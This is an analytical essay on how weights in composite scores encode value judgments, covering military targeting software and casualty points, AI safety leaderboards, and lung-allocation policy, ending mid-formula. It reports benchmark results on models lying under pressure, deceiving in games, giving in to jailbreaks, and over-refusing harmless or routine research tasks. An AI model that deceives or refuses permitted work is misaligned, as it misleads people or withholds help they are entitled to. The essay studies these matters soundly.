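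One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

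The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public does not know what the software displayed about the building, whether anyone estimated civilian deaths there, or who approved the strike and on what grounds.

No weight or casualty threshold is at fault in any of these accounts. If outdated intelligence led the staff to think the school was a military building, their estimate of civilian deaths may have been close to zero, and giving that estimate a larger weight would not have protected anyone. If they ignored a warning, the fault lay in how people handled information. A badly chosen weight could have mattered only if someone had predicted the deaths and accepted them, and no published evidence shows that anyone did.

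The tempo matters under any of these explanations. Checking whether a building has changed use takes time, so a staff that attacks 1,000 targets in a day must either have a very large number of people checking or trust earlier checks.

### Whether commanders should put points on lives

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), argue that commanders should state their values as numbers before the fighting starts. They divide a decision into listing the options, identifying the possible results of each, estimating the probabilities, and deciding how much each result is worth. They would leave most of the work to software but reserve the last step for people.

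In an example from DeWees and colleagues, a commander gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 for losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without loss then scores 1,000, the same as destroying two carriers and losing two fighters. A commander who strongly prefers one of these results should change the points. DeWees and colleagues want software to present many such choices, so that commanders see what their numbers imply before anyone acts on them.

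Converting the original weights for the three plans into this form makes their trade-offs easier to see. If success is worth 1,000 points, each hour of delay subtracts 8.3 points and each noncombatant death subtracts 12.5. Eighty deaths would therefore cancel out a guaranteed success, which is far from obvious from the weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law, calls it a quantification fallacy to assume that measurable inputs and outputs can capture the moral and legal complexity of war. In her view, proportionality requires a commander to judge each attack in its circumstances, with experience and in good faith. She expects numbers to affect that judgment even when they are only advisory, because people defer to software, fix on the first figure they see and gradually lose the skill of deciding on their own. She regards the casualty cut-off as an example,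 since a figure meant to determine who approves a strike can come to define how much harm is normal.

The best reply on behalf of DeWees and colleagues is that the software will contain values even if the commander refuses to state them. Any formula that ranks plans contains a trade-off between deaths and other goals, and if the commander didn't set it, a developer did. Unaided judgment also looks unreliable. Half of the officers who gave Statman and colleagues a number for the headquarters chose one below 30 or above 200. Stated points would at least let a superior see that two officers were applying very different standards.

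Dorsey's best reply is that the points leave out the facts needed to judge whether they are right. Eighty deaths for one success might be defensible if success meant stopping an invasion, but not if it meant capturing a minor crossroads. The same number of points cannot suit both, and the legal test depends on the circumstances of each attack. DeWees and colleagues would let commanders adjust the points, but they also suggest building them in beforehand so that systems can act at machine speed, even when the commander is absent, which would leave nobody time to notice that the points no longer fit.

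The two sides are closer on measurement than they seem. Dorsey wants armed forces to compare the harm they predicted with the harm they caused, using the same measures before and after an attack, which requires a good deal of counting. But she opposes letting a calculation decide whether the harm was excessive. DeWees and colleagues themselves say that a rational choice under their method is not necessarily an ethical one.

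Their proposal works best for choosing among plans that a person has already judged lawful, where stating the trade-off is better than hiding it in a formula. It is weakest in its most ambitious use, letting values set in advance stand in for an absent commander. The US military's experience with the casualty cut-off supports Dorsey on that point. Officers set the number in advance to save time, and at least one soldier came to treat it as the answer.

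## Overall scores on AI safety leaderboards

Unlike armed forces, which seldom publish the formulas in their planning software, the makers of AI safety leaderboards usually publish their formulas and the results that go into them. Anyone can therefore work out how large a gain on one measure offsets a given loss on another in the overall score.

### How five overall scores are built

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, averages a language model's scores on five equally weighted tests. The researchers picked the tests to cover different kinds of risk. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 obviously harmful requests, HarmBench has 321 harder ones, and AnthropicRedTeam contains conversations in which testers tried to draw out harmful answers. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound harmful, such as how to "kill"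 a computer process. Because each test has the same weight regardless of its length, one SimpleSafetyTests request counts as much as about three HarmBench requests.

The industry consortium MLCommons launched the AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. It tests chatbots with prompts from twelve hazard categories and measures the share of answers that violate its rules. The grade depends mainly on how that share compares with that of reference models. A chatbot with half to one and a half times as many violations as the reference is rated "Good", and one with more than three times as many is rated "Poor". Every violation counts equally, so helping someone infringe a copyright affects the grade as much as helping someone build a bomb.

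According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center's Risk Index averages six tests on a scale of 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests measure how readily a model answers hazardous virology questions, gives in to attacks, overstates its confidence, lies under pressure, and deceives or harms others in text-based games.

Libra-Leaderboard, which Haonan Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines a safety score S and a capability score C, both from 0 to 1. It ranks models by their distance from a perfect result on both:

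d = √((1 − S)² + (1 − C)²)

Models with a smaller distance rank higher. The weights on safety and capability vary with a model's scores. For a model with safety score S and capability score C, a point of safety is worth (1 − S)/(1 − C) points of capability. That is a quarter of a point for a model with 0.9 on safety and 0.6 on capability, and four points if the two scores are swapped. The rule gives developers the most credit for improving whichever score is lower.

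The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and each gave the companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decided which ones mattered most.

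| Score | What it combines | Weights | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Five tests of a model | One fifth each | The researchers who built it |
| AILuminate | Violations across 12 hazards | Every violation counts once | MLCommons |
| Risk Index | Six tests of a model | One sixth each | Center for AI Safety |
| Libra-Leaderboard | Safety and capability | Vary with the two scores | The researchers who built it |
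| AI Safety Index | Expert grades in six domains | One sixth per domain, none fixed within a domain | The institute, then each reviewer |

Equal weighting is a value judgment here, as it is in other composite scores. The AI Safety Index has ten indicators for information sharing and four for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Each category has a weight of 17 percent, but averaging the 37 indicators directly would have given information sharing 27 percent and existential safety 11 percent.

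Missing results affect the weights too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ in the index's HELM Safety results, probably because the run failed, since random guessing would score higher. Its total of 0.87 is the average of the other four tests. Including the zero would lower the total to 0.70 and move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh of eight models.

Leaving out a missing test amounts to assuming that the model would have scored its average from the other tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 has no result for the Risk Index's test of resistance to attacks, so its total of 56.3 covers only five tests. Higher scores are worse, and any result above 64.5 on the sixth test would have put Qwen3.6 behind Gemini. Five of the seven models that took that test scored 68 or higher.

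### Two totals as exchange rates

The table gives the Risk Index results for three models in May 2026.

| Test (lower is safer) | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to attacks | 44.5 | 41.5 | 90.1 |
| Answering hazardous virology questions | 42.3 | 84.0 | 43.9 |
| Overconfidence on exam questions | 28.1 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| Lying under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 | 48.3 |
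| Deception in games | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 |
| Harm in games | 20.8 | 24.4 | 3.9 |
| Average | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.1 |

Each test has the same weight and scale, so a one-point drop in overconfidence offsets a one-point rise in willingness to answer dangerous biology questions. If a new version of a model answers ten more of every hundred hazardous virology questions, the developer can keep the model's score unchanged by reducing its overconfidence on exam questions by ten points.

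Overconfidence arguably matters, because far more people rely on a model's answers than ask it about viruses. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if a point on the overconfidence test mattered exactly as much as a point on the virus test. That one-to-one rate arises because both tests happen to run from 0 to 100, and it would change if the center measured either one differently.

The weights affect the order of the models. GPT-5.5 answers almost twice as many virology questions as Grok 4.3, but beats it by 4.8 points overall because it resists attacks much better and lies less. Raising the weight on virology from 17 to 26 percent would put Grok ahead. A government worried mainly about engineered pandemics might well choose such a weight, while a company that lets AI agents handle its email would care more about attacks.

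In the AI Safety Index, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and so on down to 0 for an F, with steps of 0.3 or 0.4 for the pluses and minuses. A gain of one full grade in any other domain therefore offsets a loss of one full grade in existential safety. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points despite a D+ in existential safety. If that grade fell to an F, the company could make up the loss by rising one step in each of four other domains, for instance from C+ to B− in risk assessment and from B to B+ in governance.

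A company with an F in existential safety and an A in everything else would average 3.33, a B+, which is far above any company's total in July. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the grade is for. A customer choosing a chatbot may reasonably care more about current harms and privacy. Someone who thinks advanced AI might kill everyone will not accept that a good whistleblowing policy makes up for having no plan to control it, and would want a veto or a cap on the total. The Future of Life Institute prints all six domain grades next to the total, so a reader can at least see the D+.

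It is impossible to calculate how much one indicator counts relative to another within a domain, because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential and each reviewer may have used different weights. The written comments suggest that reviewers did not always treat companies alike. Military use of AI was a new indicator in July, and the evidence covered defense work by several companies, but reviewers explicitly counted it against only Anthropic.

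The index also counts the release of model weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, as good on one indicator and bad on another. Releasing weights helps users keep their data private but also lets people remove the safeguards. The overall effect on a company's score depends on how each reviewer balances the two. This matters most for the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai and the French company Mistral, which release the weights of their most advanced models.

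### What happened when researchers changed the weights

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested how far the choice of weights changes a safety leaderboard. They ran 46 tests on 121 language models and grouped the results into nine areas, such as privacy, code security and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The default overall score is the plain average of the nine area scores. They wrote five more sets of weights for different kinds of user and reranked the top 15 models under each.

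| Profile | What it emphasizes | Model in first place | Rank of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nothing | GPT-5 mini | 7 |
| Healthcare | Factual accuracy, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 |
| Code assistant | Code security, resistance to attacks | GPT-5 mini | 14 |
| Customer chatbot | Fairness, few needless refusals, robustness to unusual wording | Gemini 3 Flash | 5 |
| Content moderator | Safety, resistance to jailbreaks, few needless refusals | GPT-5 mini | 12 |
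| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o | 1 |

Four different models came first under the six profiles. On average, switching from one profile to another reversed the order of 27 percent of model pairs. Eight of the 15 models moved by more than five places between their best and worst ranks. GPT-4o moved the most, by 13 places, because it had the best privacy score but resisted jailbreaks poorly. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 never moved by more than two places.

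The researchers chose the profile weights themselves, drawing on regulatory and operational guidelines, and call them "one reasonable instantiation". A hospital might choose quite different weights. To check whether the result depended on these profiles, the researchers also generated 10,000 random sets of weights, with every possible combination equally likely.

Eight models ranked first under at least one random set of weights, but one of the four that led under equal weights (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5) ranked first in 82 percent of the draws. With all the models included, a random set of weights reversed the order of about 11 percent of model pairs on average. In a typical draw, only 67 percent of the usual top five stayed in the top five.

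The broad tiers are fairly trustworthy. A model that does badly under equal weights will do badly under most others, because the strong models beat it on nearly everything. The order within the top tier depends mostly on priorities. Under equal weights, the first four models are within 1.8 points of each other, so a small change in the weights can rearrange them. A buyer could sensibly use the overall score to draw up a shortlist, but would need to set their own weights to choose from it.

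The random test may overstate how stable the rankings are for a particular buyer. The 11 percent figure includes many pairs in which one model is plainly better, while the 27 percent figure covers only strong models. The random weights are also equal on average, so they tend to favor the models that lead under equal weights. A hospital that cares intensely about privacy would give it more weight than a typical draw does.

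However, some of the reversals between profiles are too small to mean much. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5 mini under the healthcare profile by 81.6 to 81.2, and most tests gave each model each prompt only once. Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study, but the finding about close rankings probably still applies because it depends on the leading models having different strengths.

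In the AI Safety Index, too, the tiers are stable but some ranks could easily change. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so almost any weights would put it first. But Z.ai came fifth with 0.88 points and Alibaba Cloud sixth with 0.87. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, OpenAI had 2.31 points and a C+. In July it had 2.28 points, listed as a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text. The difference of 0.03 points is far too small to justify a change of grade.

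### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model can avoid answering harmful requests by refusing anything that sounds risky, but it will then also refuse many harmless requests. This over-refusal can withhold information that people need, for example when a nurse asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid it.

Deniz and colleagues found that models with better jailbreak resistance tend to answer fewer harmless requests (correlation −0.39). Models that score higher on general safety tests also tend to answer fewer, though the correlation is weaker (−0.22). Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest safety score of the leading models, 99.3, but refused about a third of the harmless requests.

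These correlations are modest, so developers can partly avoid the conflict. GPT-5 mini scored about 90 on resisting jailbreaks and 88 on answering harmless requests. Most models still showed some trade-off. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on jailbreaks but 12 points lower on harmless requests. Equal weights favor Claude Haiku 4.5, but a shop that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions might prefer Gemini 3 Flash. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes similar conflicts between privacy and fairness and between safety and accuracy, and states that no framework exists for navigating them.

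A leaderboard's mix of test questions determines how much needless refusals lower the overall score, though this weight often isn't stated. In HELM Safety, only XSTest penalizes over-refusal directly. XSTest makes up 20 percent of the total score, and 250 of its 450 prompts are harmless, so answering harmless requests has a weight of 0.2 × 250/450, or 11 percent. Refusing harmful requests accounts for 69 percent, and the bias test for the other 20. A gain of one percentage point in refusing harmful requests therefore offsets an increase of about six points in over-refusal.

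A model that refused every prompt, including the bias questions, would score 0.69 if the judges gave it full marks for each correct refusal and none for the others. Mistral Large 3, which tried to answer, scored 0.67. In aiXamine's default total, over-refusal has half the combined weight of safety and resistance to jailbreaks. AILuminate gives it no weight, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would have no violations.

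Even a test that measures both refusals of legitimate work and compliance with hazardous requests has to weight the two errors to produce an overall score. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 107 expert-written tasks for AI agents that do biological research, of which 61 are routine and 46 conceal a biosecurity hazard. Across 16 combinations of models and supporting software, agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks at least as often as hazardous ones.

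If each agent were scored by the share of tasks it handled correctly, one that never refused would score 57 percent and one that always refused would score 43 percent. If the experts had written 61 hazardous tasks and 46 routine ones instead of the reverse, the agent that always refused would score higher. The number of tasks of each type would determine which error lowered the score more, even if the experts had no view about which error is worse.

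Copying the mix of requests in real use would not settle the matter, because the two errors do different amounts of damage. Let p be the share of requests that are hazardous, and let H be how many times worse it is to answer a hazardous request than to refuse a harmless one. One percentage point of hazardous requests answered then does as much damage as

pH / (1 − p)

percentage points of harmless requests refused. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous and answering it is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the rate is 0.1, and over-refusal deserves most of the weight. If answering is a million times as bad, the rate is 100, and over-refusal hardly counts. Usage records could supply p, but H is a value judgment.

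Few safety benchmarks account for how severe a failure is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely wholly or mainly on pass rates. A pass rate gives every failure the same weight, whether the model wrote an insult or a recipe for a pathogen. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels with research, industry standards or published policies. Yu and colleagues also show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in risk once researchers account for how often each kind of request occurs in real use.

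Scale Labs' FORTRESS benchmark instead reports harm and over-refusal separately. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for a plan to repeat a crime and a request for a history of it. A model that refuses both does well on harm and badly on over-refusal. Readers can decide how to weigh the two results against each other, and they have to do so if they want a ranking.

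### How the marking moves the scores

Harmful answers must be identified before test results can be averaged, and language models now do most of this grading. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges, partly because other models would not grade some answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully graded only 73 percent of the answers in one difficult batch, and its failures were often refusals to grade harmful text.

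Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of scorer affects benchmark results. They took five benchmarks that base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe. Each of 13 open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers marked each answer.

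The differences were very large. The table shows the share of answers each scorer marked as unsafe for prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

| Scorer | Share of the same answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful details. If a model explains in general terms how criminals exploit data breaches, a strict scorer will mark the answer as harmful and a lenient one will not. The right score depends on how much someone values public knowledge of such crimes compared with the small help the answer might give a criminal.

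Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models. The researchers call the comparison suggestive because the sample was small and the statistical test was borderline. They also did not separate the effect of the judge model from that of its instructions. Still, the table alone shows that an unsafe rate means little without a description of the scorer.

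A scorer that lowers every model's score equally does not change the ranking, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared ranks. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it hardly distinguished between models. Across the other scorers, the safest model always ranked among the three safest, and two models whose safeguards had been removed always ranked among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance, in the middle of the ranking, moved by as many as nine places. Changing the weights in aiXamine likewise moved models in the middle more than those at the extremes.

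Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. They ranked the models in much the same order for fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the average was only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence and 0.29 for privacy. A high weight on privacy in an overall score might therefore reward quite different models depending on which benchmark is used to measure it.

### Ranking instead of averaging

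An overall score can be based on how models rank against each other on each test, so that nobody has to decide how a point on an overconfidence test compares with a point on a virology test. Stanford's original HELM leaderboard, a broader test of language models, used the mean win rate, which is how often a model beats the others, averaged across tests. Adding up each model's rank on every test gives the same order if no results are missing.

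Adding up ranks instead of averaging scores changes which model comes out safest on the Risk Index. Among the seven models with complete results, Claude Opus 4.7 leads by 7.5 points on average score, but GPT-5.5 has the lower rank total, at 14 to Opus's 16. Most of Opus's lead came from virology, where it answered half as many hazardous questions as GPT-5.5. That 42-point gap counts as two places in the ranking. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by only 4 points on deception in games, but this counts as four places because three other models fall between them.

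Two of those three, Gemini and DeepSeek, account for GPT-5.5's entire lead. Without them in the table, GPT-5.5 and Opus tie at 13, though neither model has changed. Suppose a developer adds three weak models to the original seven, and they fall between Opus and GPT-5.5 on virology and below both on everything else. GPT-5.5's virology rank then drops by three places, and Opus wins by 16 to 17. A company could therefore help its best model by submitting several poor ones.

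Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt (2024) showed in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that this problem is general. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Arrow's theorem, which is related to the result that limits pairwise methods for comparing plans, then implies that under any reasonable way of combining ranks, the order of two models will sometimes depend on which other models are included.

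Zhang and Hardt studied 11 benchmarks that combine ranks and 7 that average scores. They found that the more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the order of the models (its diversity), the more its overall ranking could shift after irrelevant changes (its sensitivity). In the benchmarks that average scores, an irrelevant change is one that moves a test's scores closer together without changing their order, as random errors in an answer key would. This reduces the test's influence on the overall score.

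This is a particular problem for safety leaderboards. If all the tests agree, the combined ranking is stable, but one test would have been nearly enough. Testing virology, honesty and resistance to attacks separately is useful because models good at one may be bad at another, but the combined ranking is least stable when that happens. Averaging scores at least preserves the size of the differences, which matters when one model answers twice as many dangerous questions as another. Combining ranks makes more sense when the scales are so arbitrary that the size of a gap means nothing.

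### The makers' defenses and the users of the totals

The best defense of a standard total is that developers would otherwise choose their own tests, and they have a motive to omit the ones their models fail. Equal weights on five tests chosen by outsiders are crude, but they are harder for developers to manipulate. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on the leading models by March 2024. Developers who did report safety results usually chose a narrow set of tests.

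Kaiyom and colleagues, who made HELM Safety, acknowledge that it cannot certify a model as safe and that the best models are still very likely to behave unsafely at times. They had already noticed in 2024 that the top scores were converging. By May 2026, three models scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so the total score no longer distinguished the leading models.

The Center for AI Safety argues that its index compares models fairly because it runs the same tests on every model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, the index's six tests have little correlation with general ability, which makes it harder for a company to present a more capable model as a safer one. Libra-Leaderboard, by contrast, gives credit for capability. That suits a buyer who wants a useful model, but as Yu and colleagues point out, a more capable model may be more dangerous because it can help design weapons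 that a weaker one could not.

The Future of Life Institute argues that the single set of grades in its index lets the public compare companies' scattered promises. It leaves the weights within each domain to reviewers so they can emphasize what they consider most critical, and acknowledges that this conflicts with consistency. The argument for expert discretion is strongest when the evidence is hard to count, as with a company's culture, but it is weakest when readers want to know why a grade changed. The institute added two indicators and a new reviewer in July, so part of any change in grades since December may reflect the new criteria rather than a change in a company's conduct.

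There is little evidence that buyers act on the overall scores. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told its business readers that the grades raised questions about how AI vendors govern themselves, but this coverage does not show that buyers used the grades. The graded companies pay the AI Safety Index some attention, since five of the nine answered its 35-question survey. However, xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began.

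Individual benchmarks have more documented uses than overall scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that developers cite them in reports published with new models, and that auditors use them when recommending whether to release a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols. This requirement gives regulators a reason to look at benchmark results, but it does not specify which tests to combine or how to weight them.

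The clearest case of people using the overall scores is in another leaderboard, the AI Safety Index, which gives its reviewers the totals from HELM Safety, the Risk Index and two similar benchmarks as evidence of current harms. All four include tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a developer can improve several totals at once by making its model refuse more. Reviewers may discount the overlap, and some dismissed good benchmark results as "basic functionality". Meta's latest model had no score on any of the four, so its grade of D− for current harms had to rest on other evidence, such as its record on children's safety.

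## Why weights go unrevised, and what happens when they are revised

Weights often stay in use after the reasons for choosing them no longer apply. US Army officers were still using a spreadsheet of weapon scores in 2011, although the Army had devised such scores for a war in Europe that never came. There are several plausible explanations, but some have better evidence than others.

### Why weights stay in place

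The best-documented obstacle to revising weights is that nobody can see them. Until 2023, US policy for donated lungs sorted patients into groups by age, blood type and distance from the donor hospital, then ranked the patients within each group by a medical score. It stated no weight for distance. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) estimated the weights that would best reproduce the resulting order. For adult donors, the estimates were 81 percent for distance and 10 percent for medical priority, as Miller and Alcorn (2021) report in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the policy, had never examined its rules that way. When it surveyed patients, professionals and the public in 2020, most groups gave a low rank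 to efficiency, which includes distance.

People had objected to the use of geography before. A lawsuit in New York led OPTN to abolish its local service areas in 2017, but the new rule still put patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor first. The plaintiffs could see a boundary on a map, but no document showed the 81 percent. This case is good evidence that secrecy keeps weights in place longer, though that remains an inference.

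Totals can hide a problem too. In the first three months of the new lung policy, transplants rose by about 16 percent, while transplants for patients with blood type O fell by 10 percent. The Human Development Index's 2010 change of formula was also not visible in its country rankings. It is a reasonable conjecture that people who see only a total complain less.

The wish for comparable figures is harder to separate from other motives in the case of the official US poverty line. The line began as three times the cost of a minimal diet, because a 1955 survey found that families spent about a third of their income on food. Families now spend a much smaller share on food, but officials have mostly adjusted the line only for prices. A National Academy of Sciences panel recommended a replacement in 1995, and since 2011 the Census Bureau has published a newer measure alongside the old one. Keeping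 the old line preserves a long series of figures, but it also avoids disrupting the many benefits whose rules depend on it.

People's interests affect which weights they prefer. In OPTN's 2020 survey, respondents from the organizations that recover organs ranked efficiency higher than other respondents did. An AI developer at the top of a leaderboard has a similar reason to defend the leaderboard's weights, but any claim that developers have blocked a revision is conjecture.

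The evidence on software defaults comes from other fields. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) found that a large share of employees automatically enrolled in a company pension plan kept both the default contribution and the default fund. Military staffs may treat preset weights the same way, but a pension study cannot establish that.

A missing owner probably helped the Army's weapon scores survive, since manuals and training schools kept copying them. But having an owner is not enough. Federal rules have required regular reviews of lung allocation since 2000, and the medical score that OPTN introduced in 2005 still kept the same basic formula until 2023. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026) give it in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*:

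score = 100 × (P − 2W + 730) / 1095

P is the number of days a patient can expect to live in the year after a transplant, and W is the number in the next year without one. Losing a day of expected life on the waiting list therefore raised the score as much as gaining two days after a transplant. OPTN revised the models that forecast P and W in 2015 but did not change the two-to-one ratio, which is a value judgment.

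### How a fixed weight becomes wrong

A weight can go out of date when conditions change. A commander might reasonably give speed a high weight while enemy reinforcements are on the way, but that weight is too high once they have turned back. The poverty line's multiplier of three also went out of date, because food became cheaper relative to everything else.

The range of a scale can also change. Suppose better weapons reduce the expected deaths under the deadliest of the three plans from eight to two. If the software rescales to the new range, the revised weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 make one death count as much as 24 hours of delay instead of 6. If it keeps the old scale, one death still counts as much as 6 hours, but the plans' harm scores differ much less, so harm has less effect on the ranking. Similarly, a test has less effect on the ranking in an AI leaderboard when the leading models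 all score close to full marks on it.

Finally, a weight may no longer match what people value. Respondents to OPTN's survey favored giving survival before and after a transplant roughly equal priority, rather than the original two-to-one ratio. They were not the people who had set that ratio, so the difference may reflect a disagreement between groups more than a change of mind. In either case, checking the forecasts would not have revealed the mismatch.

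### Lung allocation

The new score replaced the older one on March 9, 2023, and has a maximum of 100 points. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists its original and current weights.

| Criterion | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
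| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Efficiency of travel and placement | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's lung committee began with the estimated weights in the old rules, then asked the community to compare criteria in pairs using the analytic hierarchy process. The 196 people who responded gave the most priority to children, survival before and after a transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match. They were volunteers, so their answers may not represent patients or the public. The committee also consulted patient groups, professional societies and people at meetings in all 11 transplant regions. Some respondents objected that one year was too short to judge survival after a transplant, and the committee extended the period to five years.

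Analysts simulated ten sets of weights. They predicted that the set OPTN eventually adopted, which weighted urgency and later survival equally, would cut deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260. Keeping urgency at twice the weight of later survival was predicted to cut them to 231, or 29 fewer. The share of recipients who died within two years was almost the same under both sets, at 23.4 and 23.7 percent. The case for equal weights therefore depended on the survey and on longer-term survival, which two-year figures don't fully measure.

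The simulations misled the committee about blood type. Patients with type O, about half of the waiting list, can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules generally offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced this preference with points for patients who have fewer compatible donors. Blood type had a weight of 5, but its scale gave type O patients only 9.1 percent of that, or 0.455 points, as Swanner (2023) explains in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*.

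Type O patients received 276 transplants in the first three months, compared with 308 in the three months before, while patients with every other blood type received more. Type O patients' share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 percent. That drop is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, though the fall of 32 transplants alone might be. The committee had earlier considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because the simulation predicted that type O patients would gain. Staff then discovered that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types.

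The correction was fast. The committee received the three-month figures in July 2023, held a two-week public comment period from August 24, and won the board's approval on September 22. The new rule took effect on September 27, less than seven months after the policy began.

The revision left the weight at 5 but changed the scale so that type O patients get all 5 points, while type AB patients get none. If the scale for survival after a transplant runs from zero to five full years, type O patients' advantage over type AB patients rose from the equivalent of 33 days of predicted survival to a year. Anyone who compared only the published weights would have missed this change.

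In the three months after the correction, lung-alone transplants to type O patients rose by 11.6 percent, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*. Death rates on the waiting list were similar or lower for every blood type. The median distance between donor and transplant hospitals rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles, so some efficiency was lost. In October 2025, OPTN was still looking for ways to improve type O patients' access (OPTN, 2025).

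The policy as a whole did well in its first year. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that the waiting-list death rate, which also counts patients who became too sick for surgery, fell by 29 percent. The simulations had predicted fewer deaths, but the transplant rate rose when they had predicted it would fall. A federal official later cautioned that the improvements may have other causes.

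A second revision has been much more contentious. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, linked the new score to a rise in organs going to patients out of order. The board asked the lung committee for changes. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2025), 12 committee members voted to keep the weights while they monitored a recent improvement. When asked which change they would make if they had to make one, nine picked a 15 percent weight on efficiency with a new distance scale, and three abstained.

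Three days later, the board raised the weight to 15 percent as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025). The measure expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. The other weights all shrank in proportion, so their ratios to each other did not change. But a point on any other criterion's scale lost 37 percent of its value relative to efficiency, even before the change in the distance scale.

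Modeling predicted journeys about 100 nautical miles shorter and slightly more deaths on the waiting list, although the increase was within the margin of error. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) strongly opposes the change and says the evidence justifies neither the policy nor the process. In a comment on OPTN's proposal, Neeraj Sinha pointed out that nobody had published a model of the combined effect on type O patients of the three successive changes to blood type priority. The 2023 correction restored a goal the committee already had, but the 2025 change gave one goal more weight at the expense of the others, so it needed agreement on values as well as on data.

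### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. It counts the losses in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. From its first results in 1993, the study counted a year of life differently depending on a person's age. Christopher Murray, one of its founders, set out the formula in *Quantifying the Burden of Disease* (1994):

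weight at age x = C × x × e^(−0.04x)

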